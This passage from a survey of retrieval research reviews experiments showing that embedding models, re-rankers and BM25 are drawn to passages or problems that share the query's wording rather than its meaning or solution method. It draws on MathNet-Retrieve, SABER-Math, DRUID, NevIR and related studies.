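| Parsed quantities | Fewer if the extractor reads both texts correctly | Fewer when units differ, but a quantity may belong to the wrong thing |
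| Trained number representations | Fewer for the comparisons they have learned, possibly more for similar numbers | Little direct evidence |

Exact matching suits product codes, version numbers and dates, and Opitz and Michail acknowledge that similar spelling is often useful for these. But it rejects good matches when the same quantity is written differently or the exact value is unimportant. Embedding models can have this problem too. The error analysis in *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) gives the example of a search for "3 fairy tales", where a text with five might get a low score although the reader would probably be happy with it.

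Placeholders are safest where the values are interchangeable. When Almasian and colleagues masked all the values in FinQuant to see how much their models used them, performance fell, and it fell more for the fine-tuned models.

*Learning Numeral Embeddings* (2020) describes an early method that represents each number as a weighted average of the learned vectors for a set of typical numbers. "2000" and "2,000" get the same vector, and numbers of similar size get similar vectors. That similarity helps with prices, but it could make a system confuse model 2000 with model 2001.

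A single query may need more than one of these methods. For "iPhone 11 under $500", a search engine has to match the 11 exactly but compare the 500 with prices. Parsing can also help with mathematical word problems, because it distinguishes 240 kilometres from 240 apples, but two problems about 240 kilometres may still need different operations. *MWPRanker* (2023), a search tool for such problems, therefore compares the algebraic expressions behind them.

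## Experiments on finding problems with the same solution method

Someone stuck on a mathematics problem may learn more from a solved problem that needs the same method than from one with similar wording. Mathematicians can state the same problem in symbols, in plain language or as a story about theatre seats, and these versions may share few words. Changing "<" to ">" can change a problem's answer without changing any of its words. People disagree about whether some ordinary questions mean the same thing, but mathematicians can often settle this for two problems, for instance by finding a number that solves only one.

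### Matching word problems by their equations

The solution method for a school word problem is often a short series of arithmetic operations, such as the single division that solves both the train and cyclist questions. *MWPRanker* uses a neural network to turn each problem into an algebraic expression and replaces the numbers with placeholders. It then arranges the expression as a tree and searches for other problems whose trees have the same operators in the same places.

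*MWPRanker*'s examples include two problems about the total number of John's apples and Mary's oranges. One gives both quantities and needs only addition, while the other describes the number of oranges indirectly and also needs multiplication and subtraction. A method based on vector similarity would treat the two as close matches. In a small test on two collections of word problems, annotators accepted 84% and 85% of *MWPRanker*'s suggestions as having the same solution, compared with 62% and 43% for vector similarity.

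The method depends on the network producing the right expression. It also distinguishes 2 × (a + b) from 2 × a + 2 × b, which are always equal but have different trees. Many competition problems have no single expression to compare because they ask for a proof or for every number with some property.

### MathNet-Retrieve

In *MATHNET*, Alshammari, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 30,676 problems from mathematical olympiads and used about 15,000 of them as queries in a retrieval test called MathNet-Retrieve. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each problem at three levels of disguise without changing the mathematics. It also wrote decoys, which keep most of the wording but change the problem. Gemini and GPT-5 then checked whether the pairs were equivalent, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which both models agreed.

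One of the original problems asks for all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, d + 1 divides n or is prime. The table gives each version's Jaccard overlap with the original, counting words, letters and numbers as tokens.

| Version | What changes | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The letters n and d become m and k, and the two alternatives swap places | 0.58 |
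| Medium | "Divides" becomes a statement about remainders, and "prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors" | 0.46 |
| Hard | A theatre manager arranges n seats in rows of d and then lengthens the rows by one seat | 0.31 |
| Decoy | The condition now applies when d² divides n + 1, and d − 1 replaces d + 1 in one place | 0.94 |

The original has four solutions (1, 2, 4 and 12), while the decoy has infinitely many, including 3. Yet the decoy shares nearly all its tokens with the original, and the hard version shares less than a third.

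Every version of every problem goes into one collection of 117,088 texts. The researchers score the same ranking three times, each time with a different version as the correct item.

| Embedding model | Easy: Recall@1 / Recall@10 | Medium: Recall@1 / Recall@10 | Hard: Recall@1 / Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | 11.4% / 96.9% | 2.5% / 91.6% | 0.01% / 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.8% / 92.1% | 2.9% / 87.2% | 0.01% / 36.9% |
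| text-embedding-3-large | 6.8% / 86.9% | 1.6% / 81.9% | 0.00% / 15.6% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 6.8% / 91.1% | 1.3% / 65.5% | 0.00% / 5.7% |

The scoring exaggerates the failure at the hard level. When the hard version is the gold item, the easy and medium versions count as wrong, even though they are also equivalent to the query. Only one text can rank first for each query, so even a system that always ranked an equivalent problem first could average at most 33% Recall@1 across the three levels.

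Adding the three Recall@1 scores gives the share of queries for which any equivalent problem ranked first, which is a fairer measure. This share is 13.8% for the Gemini model and 17.7% for the Qwen model, so both models ranked a non-equivalent problem first for more than four in five queries.

### What came first instead

*Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) examined these errors more closely by running 500 of the queries against all 117,088 texts, using gemini-embedding-001 and a larger Qwen model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. At the hard level, neither model ranked the gold item first for any query, but Gemini ranked it in the top ten for 55.4% of queries and Qwen for 21.0%. At the easy level, Gemini ranked it first for 12.2% of queries and in the top ten for 97.6%, while the figures for Qwen were 8.6% and 95.2%.

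Their counts of errors show what took first place.

| First result | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy made from the query | 84.0% | 89.2% |
| The easy version | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The medium version | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| The hard version | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some other problem | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Each query has three equivalent versions and about three decoys in the collection. A model that found these texts but ordered them at random would put an equivalent version first about half the time. Gemini did so for only 14.8% of queries and Qwen for only 10.0%.

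To see whether wording might be responsible, Rashid and Kellis gave each candidate a lexical score. The score is the average of the candidate's Jaccard overlap with the query, a measure of how few character edits separate the two texts, and the ratio of their lengths. In 95.2% to 99.8% of misses, depending on the model and level, the winning wrong candidate had a higher lexical score than the gold item. This fits a bias towards shared wording but isn't independent evidence of one, because the decoys keep the query's wording by design, so almost any decoy that wins will also have the higher lexical score.

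One query is to find all positive integers n for which √(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x for every real number x ≥ n. The answers are n = 1 and n = 2.

| Rank | Candidate | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decoy: the same text with "<" changed to ">" | 0.860 |
| 2 | Decoy: a product instead of a sum | 0.840 |
| 3 | Medium version | 0.831 |
| 4 | Easy version, the gold item | 0.821 |
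| 5 | Decoy: cube roots instead of square roots | 0.816 |
| 6–10 | Unrelated problems | 0.75–0.79 |

With the inequality reversed, no n works, because x eventually outgrows any fixed number of square roots. The gold item keeps the original inequality but renames n and writes the sum in compact notation. These changes lowered the cosine similarity more than reversing the inequality did.

Because the gaps between candidates are so small, slight differences in the embeddings can change the rankings. Rashid and Kellis obtained embeddings from two services running the same Qwen model. The two vectors for each text were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.995, but at the hard level one service had the gold item in its top ten for 17 queries where the other did not, and the reverse was true for one query.

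*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes a small set of correct and incorrect statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. Statements with similar wording had similar embeddings, even when only some of them were correct. The paper compares this to the way novices are said to sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by the underlying principle.

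### Household tasks

Rashid and Kellis ran a similar test on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which a program carries out household tasks. Each of the 336 records in the collection contains an instruction, such as to heat an object and put it somewhere, followed by the program's actions. The queries were 118 other instructions. The tasks fall into six types, and a result was correct if its type matched the query's. Stricter versions of the test also required the result to involve a different object from the query, or both a different object and a different place to put it.

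| What counts as correct | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task type, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same task type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same task type, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

Rashid and Kellis conclude from the last row that the models follow the query's literal words, which steer them away from records that share only its procedure. But the counts are small. The three models were right for 13, 10 and 8 queries, when chance would give about 17, and Qwen's 13 could easily be bad luck.

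The stricter versions also make low scores likely, because they keep records with the same task type and the same object in the collection but count them as wrong. For a query about putting a remote control on the sofa, for example, a record about putting a remote control in an armchair counts as wrong. A system that recognised every task type but ranked same-object records first would score far below chance. The results therefore show that object names strongly influence the rankings, but not that the embeddings ignore the procedure. Removing the same-object records before ranking would test more directly whether they do.

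### A lexical re-ranker as a diagnostic

Rashid and Kellis also built a deliberately naive re-ranker, which takes an embedding model's first ten results and sorts them by lexical score alone. They measured its effect as a share of the recoverable gap:

(Hit@1 after − Hit@1 before) / (Hit@10 − Hit@1 before).

A value of 100% would mean that re-ranking had moved every gold item in the top ten to first place, and a negative value means that it made the results worse.

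On the easy mathematics problems, the lexical re-ranker widened the gap by 9.1% for Gemini and 4.8% for Qwen, leaving both with a Hit@1 of about 4%. It made no difference on the hard problems, where Hit@1 was already zero. On the household tasks, when a different object was required, it closed 26% of the gap for Qwen, 36% for Gemini and 32% for MiniLM.

The researchers had expected word overlap to hurt results in both tests. They attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were built. In MathNet-Retrieve, the equivalent problems are worded differently from the query, while the decoys keep its wording, so word overlap favors the wrong answers. Nobody altered ALFWorld's instructions in this way, and a verb such as "heat" helps identify the type of task. On 40 of the household queries, a re-ranker that compared only verbs produced most of the improvement, while one that compared only the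 other content words produced little of it.

The re-ranker takes almost no compute, so Rashid and Kellis suggest it as a routine check on retrieval benchmarks. If it lowers the score, shared words are misleading among the top candidates, and if it raises the score, they are useful evidence that the embedding model hasn't fully used. Little or no change would be harder to interpret, since overlap might be uninformative or the model might already be using it fully.

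Part of the gain on household tasks may have come from ignoring the actions in each record rather than from matching words. The embeddings represented the whole record, including a long list of actions, whereas the lexical re-ranker compared the query only with the short task description. Testing embeddings of the description alone would show how much of the gain came from leaving out the actions.

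### Re-ranking with language models

Language models did much better than the lexical re-ranker on the mathematics problems. Rashid and Kellis gave three models each query and its ten candidates, and asked which candidate needed the same technique as the query. They instructed the models to ignore shared wording, variable names and numbers. All three models improved Hit@1 at both levels, but by very different amounts.

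| Re-ranker | Easy, Gemini's candidates | Easy, Qwen's candidates | Hard, Gemini's candidates | Hard, Qwen's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 63% | 5% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10% | 12% | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reasoning step by step | 45% | 55% | 23% | 27% |

The figures are shares of the recoverable gap. When Gemini Flash-Lite answered without written reasoning, it closed 44% and 41% of the gap at the hard level, but at the easy level it closed only about half the share given in the table.

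Haiku's low score on heavily disguised problems is more likely due to the scoring than to the disguise. Both levels use the same query and ten candidates but have different gold items, so a re-ranker that picks one candidate can't be right at both. The prompt also stated that exactly one candidate used the same technique, although the list often contained several equivalent versions. On Gemini's candidates, Haiku's scores imply that it chose the easy version for about 62% of queries and the hard version for 3%. Flash-Lite with reasoning chose them for about 50% and 13%. The totals, 65% and 63%, are nearly the same, so the two models probably differ less in recognising equivalent problems than in which version they choose. Both did far better than the embedding model, which ranked an equivalent version first for 14.8% of queries.

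The models might also have memorised some of the problems. To check, Rashid and Kellis compared 57 hard-level queries from famous competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the other 443. When Flash-Lite re-ranked Gemini's candidates, its success rate was 19.8 points higher on those 57 (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 33.2). The other five combinations of re-ranker and candidate list also did better on those 57, by 1.4 to 8.1 points, but each of those differences could be due to chance. Memorisation probably explains some of Flash-Lite's success. Flash-Lite may also have had an advantage because a related Gemini model wrote the rewordings and decoys.

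On the household tasks, GLM-5.2 closed 69% to 76% of the gap, compared with 43% to 59% for the other two models. In 72% to 88% of the remaining errors, the model chose a record with the right type of task but the same object as the query. The strict scoring rejected these answers, but they were reasonable because the prompt had told the models to ignore the object.

### Why better retrieval did not help a solver

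Finding an equivalent problem is useful only if it helps solve the new one. Rashid and Kellis gave a language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, 210 MathNet problems under three conditions: with no help, with a similarly worded but unrelated problem, and with an equivalent problem and its solution.

Its accuracy was between 67% and 70% in all three. The equivalent problem led to ten additional correct answers but 13 new failures. The unrelated problem led to eight additional correct answers and 11 new failures. Neither difference was statistically significant.

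The cause was a limit on answer length, which cut off about 31% of the answers. On the 127 problems where the model finished its answer under all three conditions, it was right at least 97.6% of the time whatever help it had. It could already solve nearly every problem it had room to finish, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether good retrieval helps a solver that needs it.

In an experiment by Alshammari and colleagues, experts matched 35 olympiad problems with others that were not equivalent but shared an idea. For example, both problems in one pair are about whether products of different numbers of consecutive integers can be equal. Human graders gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 84.8% without help, 89.5% with a solved problem found by an embedding model, and 97.3% with the experts' choice. GPT-5 scored 76.8%, 75.2% and 86.6% in the same three conditions. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly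 worse with the experts' choice than without help. With only 35 problems, most standard errors are between three and eight points, so the experiment suggests a benefit for some models but does not establish it.

### SABER-Math

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval on real problems, without planted decoys. The researchers started with 283,000 problems, mostly high-school and olympiad, with their solutions. A language model assigned topics to each problem and summarised the main idea of its solution in at most 30 words. The researchers then chose 1,000 queries and 150 candidates for each. Of each query's candidates, 50 had topics close to the query's, 50 had solution summaries that shared enough words with the query's summary, and 50 met both conditions.

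These conditions only determined which candidates entered the test. To grade them, a language model repeatedly compared two candidates and decided which was more relevant to the query. Comparing all possible pairs would have taken 11,175 judgments per query. The researchers reduced this to about 1,500 by holding a 20-round tournament, as in chess, in which candidates with similar records met each other. They then fitted a strength π to each candidate so that the probability of i beating j was

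π_i / (π_i + π_j),

and converted the strengths to grades from 0 to 5. A candidate can therefore earn partial credit for a related method, whereas MathNet-Retrieve accepts only one designated text.

Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and agreed with the language model 78% of the time. On the 20 comparisons they both judged, they agreed with each other 75% of the time, so the model's grades are about as reliable as one person's opinion. Candidates that met both selection conditions tended to receive the highest grades. Shared words can apparently be good evidence when the texts describe the method instead of the story.

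In the main test, each query was a problem without its solution, while the candidates included their solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also tested how well the systems found duplicates. A language model rephrased each query, and the systems had to find the rephrased version among about 71,000 texts.

| System | nDCG@10 in the main test | Median rank of the rephrased problem |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonReranker-Qwen3-32B, with query rewriting | 0.741 | Too slow to test |
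| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | 0.710 | 2 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.616 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.611 | 48 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.557 | 116 |
| BM25 | 0.416 | 436 |
| TF-IDF | 0.412 | 12,800 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.412 | 5,505 |
| BERT, without retrieval training | 0.357 | 6,047 |

The best systems were trained on data that requires reasoning. BERT scored lower than plain word counting, so a transformer is no better than word counting at this task without suitable training. Strong results on general-purpose retrieval benchmarks didn't guarantee a high score either. The model that ranked first on one of those benchmarks scored only 0.608 on this task.

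BM25 did better in the duplicate search than expected from its main score. It beat several trained models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose median rank for the rephrased problem was 2,729. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the rephrased problems kept enough rare notation for BM25 to match. Approach Zero, an older search engine that compares the structure of formulas, scored only 0.468 in the main test. But when the duplicate search was limited to a query's own 150 candidates, Approach Zero ranked the rephrased problem first 61.8% of the time, slightly ahead of Gemini's 58.1%.

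The researchers also split each query into its formulas and its words, and measured which part each system scored as more similar to the five most relevant candidates. BERT scored the formulas as more similar for 87.5% of queries, while the 32-billion-parameter ReasonReranker without query rewriting did so for only 20.6%. Weaker systems generally relied more on formulas, which can look alike in problems that need different methods.

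### Do planted decoys guarantee the failure?

The prompt behind MathNet-Retrieve specified equivalent problems that look substantially different and decoys that look deceptively similar. Low scores on this test don't measure how often ordinary searches go wrong, because hardly anyone searches a collection that contains several near-copies of their own problem with the mathematics altered. To that extent, a critic could fairly object that any system that uses word overlap is bound to fail the test, so we learn nothing new from its failure.

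Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite chose an equivalent problem for most queries from the same candidates, including the decoys. The test therefore measures a real weakness of the embedding models, though one that occurs under unusual conditions. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) found a similar weakness on another set of equivalent statements and distractors with similar wording, and reduced it by training on formal and informal versions of the same mathematics.

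The household tasks are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem. They contain no planted decoys, but the stricter scoring has much the same effect as planting decoys would, because it labels the records most similar to the query as wrong.

SABER-Math's main test gives stronger evidence because the competing problems are real and weren't chosen to mislead. Word-counting methods still fell far behind trained retrievers, so shared words are a weak guide to shared solution methods even without deliberately misleading problems. But nDCG doesn't show why an embedding model ranked a less relevant problem too high. Similar wording and a shared topic are both possible reasons.

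The search for rephrased duplicates is the closest comparison to MathNet-Retrieve. With no planted decoys, gemini-embedding-001 ranked the rephrased problem first for 34.1% of queries, compared with about 12% on MathNet-Retrieve's easy level. The comparison is rough because the problems and rewordings differ, but it suggests that decoys cause much of the failure on MathNet-Retrieve. They can't cause all of it, since ordinary problems still ranked above an equivalent one in about two thirds of the searches without decoys.

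## Experiments on passages that share the query's words

Search engines often have to find the passage that answers a question. That passage may share fewer words with the question than one that doesn't answer it.

### Six re-rankers compared with BM25

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural re-rankers are worth the extra computation. GPT-4o took 135 minutes to rank the passages in their largest dataset, while BM25 took 30 seconds on a laptop. Like Rashid and Kellis's lexical re-ranker, BM25 shows how well word overlap works on its own.

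The researchers used three datasets. Natural Questions has real search queries, with an average of 16 passages per query from a Wikipedia page. LitQA2 has questions about details in biomedical papers, with about 145 passages per question. DRUID has claims that fact-checkers have investigated, each with two to five extracts from web pages. An extract is gold if it contains enough information to support or refute the claim. The table gives Precision@1.

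| Re-ranker | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The best re-ranker beat BM25 by 39 points on Natural Questions but by only 7 on DRUID. DRUID leaves less room for a difference because on average two of a claim's four extracts are gold, so a random choice would be right about half the time. On LitQA2, the GPT models probably did badly because they could not process all the passages at once and had to sort them 20 at a time.

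### The separation metric

To find out when re-rankers fail, Hagström and colleagues measured how well BM25 separates the gold passages from the wrong ones. For a query q, the separation is

D = (highest BM25 score of any gold passage) − (highest BM25 score of any wrong passage).

Suppose someone asks, "When did the Alder Bridge open?", and the system has three equally long passages from a page about the bridge. "Alder" is worth 5 points, "bridge" 3 and "open" 2, and the system treats "opened" as "open".

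| Passage | Gold? | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| It opened to traffic in 1932, a year late. | Yes | 2 |
| The Alder Bridge is open to cyclists on Sundays. | No | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 |
| Before the bridge, people crossed by ferry. | No | 3 |

The separation D is 2 − 10 = −8. Whenever D is negative, BM25 ranks a wrong passage first. If a re-ranker judged only meaning, and the queries were otherwise equally hard, its accuracy would not depend on D. The researchers split the queries at D = −0.5 and found a large difference in accuracy between the two groups for BGE, one of the stronger re-rankers.

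| Dataset | Share of queries with D below −0.5 | BGE's precision on these | BGE's precision on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| LitQA2 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| DRUID | 20% | 0.24 | 0.85 |

All six re-rankers showed this pattern on DRUID, with a precision between 0.10 and 0.34 on the low-separation claims and between 0.77 and 0.85 on the others. Every claim has at most five extracts and at least one is gold, so choosing at random would give an average precision of at least 0.20. Cohere's re-ranker scored 0.10, so something must have drawn it towards wrong extracts. But it may have been at a disadvantage, because DRUID's creators had used a Cohere re-ranker to select the extracts.

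Hagström and colleagues suspect that the re-rankers barely beat BM25 on DRUID because web pages contain many distractors. But DRUID has the smallest share of low-separation queries, perhaps because each claim has few extracts.

They also report that on DRUID, all six re-rankers agreed more with BM25's scores than with the gold labels. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the measure must count more than one extract per claim as agreeing with BM25, which makes agreement easier. On the low-separation claims, BM25's top extract is always wrong, yet GPT-4o mini's first choice agreed with the labels 34% of the time and with BM25 75% of the time. If only BM25's top extract counted, these figures could not add up to more than 100%.

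Other evidence suggests that language models do not simply reproduce BM25's rankings. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) had three models rank 345 sets of eight news articles. The Kendall correlation with BM25's order, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. Even at 0.41, the two rankings disagree on the order of about 30% of article pairs. However, each set covered a single news topic, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when an irrelevant text shares the query's words.

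### Missing context and unclear instructions

Low separation may go together with errors for a reason other than the attraction of shared words. A passage that leaves out its subject gets a low BM25 score and is also hard for any reader to recognise as the answer. Someone who saw only "It opened to traffic in 1932" could not know what had opened. In Natural Questions, one query asks for the real names of the cast of the Indian television series *Tum Hi Ho Bandhu Sakha Tumhi*. The gold passage is a bare cast list, while the passage most similar to the query explains how the series got its title.

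Hagström and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the page title to each passage. On Natural Questions, this raised the precision of the Cohere, BGE and Jina re-rankers by 8 to 13 points. Titles also add query words, which could explain some of the gain. In the bridge example, adding "Alder Bridge" to all three passages raises the gold passage's score from 2 to 10 and the cyclist passage's only from 10 to 13, because repeated words count for less. The separation improves from −8 to −3. But if extra overlap explained all of the gains, BM25 should have improved about as much, and it gained only 4 points. Missing context therefore probably caused a good part of the errors on Natural Questions. On DRUID, where many titles were missing or inaccurate, the gain was at most 4 points.

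Some of the errors on DRUID came from the instructions. The re-rankers originally received only the claim as a query, with no instruction to find evidence about whether it was true. One claim is that WikiLeaks published a list of people with illicit money in Swiss banks. An extract that only mentions such a list is relevant to that claim but doesn't help to check it. When the researchers changed the query to ask whether the claim was accurate and to name who had made it, GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.72 to 0.79. BM25's rose only from 0.66 to 0.68. GPT-4o was evidently misled by shared wording less often when the query specified what kind of evidence was needed.

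### Changing one property at a time

The separation metric compares different queries, which may also differ in difficulty, so it can only show a correlation between overlap and errors. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more directly by giving dense retrievers pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts, such as a person's date of birth, and they turned these facts into queries. Both documents in each pair contained the answer.

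To test for literal matching, the researchers varied the form of a name. For "When was Seyhun born?", one document used "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". All six retrievers gave higher scores, on average, to documents with the query's form of the name. The t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, was between 13.3 and 17.2 over 250 pairs, where anything above 1.97 is significant. Because t grows with the number of pairs, we can divide it by √250 to get the size of the effect. The average difference was 0.84 to 1.09 standard deviations, which is large.

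When the query used the long form of the name, the retrievers gave higher scores to documents with the long form, so the match between query and document must have caused the difference, rather than a general preference for short names. Favoring an exact match isn't necessarily an error, since "Seyhun" and "Houshang Seyhoun" could be two different people, and an exact match makes it more likely that the query and document refer to the same person.

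The other tests changed the length of the document, the position of the answer and the number of times the name occurred. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with 200 pairs each on six retrievers, including ColBERT. The table's figure for names is calculated from the overall average in that paper and is lower than in the original study.

| Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score | Average t | In standard deviations |
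|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence plus the rest of the article | 15.6 | 1.10 |
| The query's form of the name | Another form of the name | 8.9 | 0.63 |
| Answer near the beginning | Answer near the end | 5.3 | 0.37 |
| Name repeated in other sentences | Name not repeated | 5.2 | 0.37 |

Length had the largest effect. Fayyaz and colleagues think that unrelated sentences dilute the answer when a retriever compresses the whole document into one vector. Preferring the shorter document does no harm if both contain the answer, and may save the reader time, but it is a problem when the shorter one lacks the answer.

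### When the preferences combine

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore built a harder test. One document repeated the name from the query twice and added a sentence that mentioned the name without giving the answer. The other contained the answer among eight sentences from an unrelated article. For the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the first document said only that the game had received mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town.

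The six dense retrievers gave the document with the answer a higher score in only 0.4% to 2.4% of 250 pairs. ColBERT did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever trained for queries that require reasoning, in 8.0%. Because the documents differ in several ways at once, the test can't show how much each preference contributed. The documents are also very artificial, since few real pages include a fact about a video game in a description of a town. BM25 would presumably fail too, because it gives higher scores to short texts and to texts that repeat the query's words.

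The researchers also tested how the choice of document affects a language model's answer. GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time when given the document that contained the answer. When given the short document that only repeated the name, it did about as well as with no document. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document, accuracy dropped by 34% compared with giving no document. Five of the six dense retrievers ranked this false document above the true one in every case, which someone could exploit to plant false information.

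Goyal and colleagues found that a smaller t-statistic doesn't always mean a weaker preference. When a language model reworded the queries, the average t over the four tests fell from 8.7 to 4.0, but the correlation between a document's score and how often it repeated the query's words more than doubled. The average t fell at least partly because the scores became noisier, which increased the standard error. On the combined test, three retrievers scored 0% to 3.6% after the rewording.

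Searching with a possible answer written by a language model worked better for one retriever, COCO-DR, which rose from 2% to 20%. It reached 26% when the researchers first trained the language model on the original article. That article contains the answer, so a real search system could not rely on the same gain.

### Searching without the question

A partial-input test removes part of the input that a system should need. If the score hardly changes, the system can succeed on that dataset without doing the intended task. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, applied this idea to QReCC, a dataset of conversations in which someone asks a series of questions. The system has to find a passage that answers the latest question, using the earlier questions and answers as context.

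With the whole conversation as the query, BM25 had a Recall@10 of 65.1%. Removing the latest question lowered this to 58.4%, about 90% of the original score. Using only the previous answer as the query gave 46.4%. People often stay on one topic, so the next gold passage tends to share words with the earlier conversation.

This result describes the dataset and does not show that a trained retriever ignores the question. Kim and Kim also trained two dense retrievers. The one trained on whole conversations reached 59.1%, and the one trained without the latest question reached 46.5%.

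| System | Topic stays the same | Topic changes |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole conversation | 90.8% | 36.3% |
| BM25, without the latest question | 90.3% | 32.8% |
| Dense retriever, whole conversation | 80.8% | 50.3% |
| Dense retriever, without the latest question | 75.5% | 30.2% |
| Dense retriever trained with hard negatives | 88.1% | 63.0% |

Removing the latest question lowered the dense retriever's score by only 5 points when the topic stayed the same but by 20 when it changed, so the retriever was using the question to some extent. Kim and Kim suspected that it didn't use the question enough because its training had compared each gold passage only with passages from other conversations, which are easy to reject by topic. They therefore ran the retriever on the training conversations and used wrong passages from its top 100 results as hard negatives for a second round of training.

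Recall@10 rose from 59.1% to 76.1% overall. It rose by 15.2 points on the first question of a conversation and by 12.7 when the topic changed, but only 7.3 when the topic stayed the same. The gains were larger where earlier turns help least, which suggests that the new retriever paid more attention to the question. It still did much better when the topic stayed the same, where earlier turns are a useful guide.

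### Overlap within and across languages

A query and passages in different languages share few words apart from names, so a re-ranker that depends on overlap should lose much of its advantage. *Relevant for the Right Reasons?* (Mao, Plank and Litschko, 2025) studied this by using Llama 3.1 8B to re-rank translated versions of MS MARCO. Relevant passages shared an average of 0.90 more words with the query than irrelevant ones when the query and passages were in the same language, but only 0.20 more when the languages differed.

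The researchers then correlated this difference with how well the model ranked the passages for each query. For the untuned model, the correlation was 0.22 within languages and 0.10 across them. Fine-tuning on English data raised these figures to 0.28 and 0.18. The correlations are weak, and they don't prove that the model used overlap, since queries that share words with their answers may simply be easier.

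For a more direct test, the researchers used 200 English examples, written by GPT-5, in which only the wrong passage shared keywords with the query. When the model being tested chose the wrong passage, they had the shared words removed from it.

| Model | Wrong choices out of 200 | Corrected when the shared words were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | – |
| Tuned on English | 62 | 31 |
| Tuned with mixed-language queries | 20 | 6 |
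| Tuned with mixed-language queries and passages | 11 | 5 |

The untuned model made no mistakes, so the weakness must have come from fine-tuning. The same English fine-tuning raised the model's mean reciprocal rank on English MS MARCO from 0.51 to 0.72. Relying more on shared words may have helped there, because shared words tend to indicate relevance in that collection. Replacing about half the training words with translations weakened the link between shared words and relevance, and the models trained this way made fewer errors.

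Removing the shared words corrected half of the English-tuned model's errors, which is good evidence that overlap contributed to them. Overlap may not have caused all 31, because rewriting a passage can also change its clarity or tone, and the experiment didn't include rewrites that kept the shared words for comparison. The model also didn't need overlap to succeed. In 204 other examples, only the relevant passage shared keywords with the query, and the model still chose correctly 97.6% of the time after those keywords were removed. Mao and colleagues ran these rewriting tests only in English, so the evidence across languages is still correlational.

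### Negation and reversed meaning

NevIR, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, tests how retrieval systems handle negation. It uses pairs of documents that differ only in a word such as "locked" or "unlocked". Each pair comes with one query for each document, and a system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time, and a system that ranked the same document first for both queries would always fail.

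Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test on its 1,380 pairs and added newer models.

| Kind of system | Share of pairs passed | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 2.0% | – |
| ColBERT, two versions | 12.8–19.8% | ColBERTv1 |
| Dense retrievers | 6.5–39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| Cross-encoders | 24.9–65.2% | A multilingual Jina re-ranker |
| Language models that rank both documents together | 11.4–77.3% | o3-mini |

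Fifteen of the 16 dense retrievers scored below 25%, probably because they usually ranked the same document first for both queries. People get every pair right. GPT-4o reached 70.1%, and newer language models would probably do better than o3-mini. The results show that most dense retrievers barely respond to a negation, but word overlap may not be the reason, since a retriever that captured only the topic of each text would fail in the same way.

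Training on NevIR's examples raised one dense retriever's NevIR score from 11.1% to 50.1%, but its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, which tests ordinary search, fell to 0.06. An earlier version from the same training run scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. In one search for a well-known person, the retrained model no longer made use of the overlap in the name and returned passages about other famous people.

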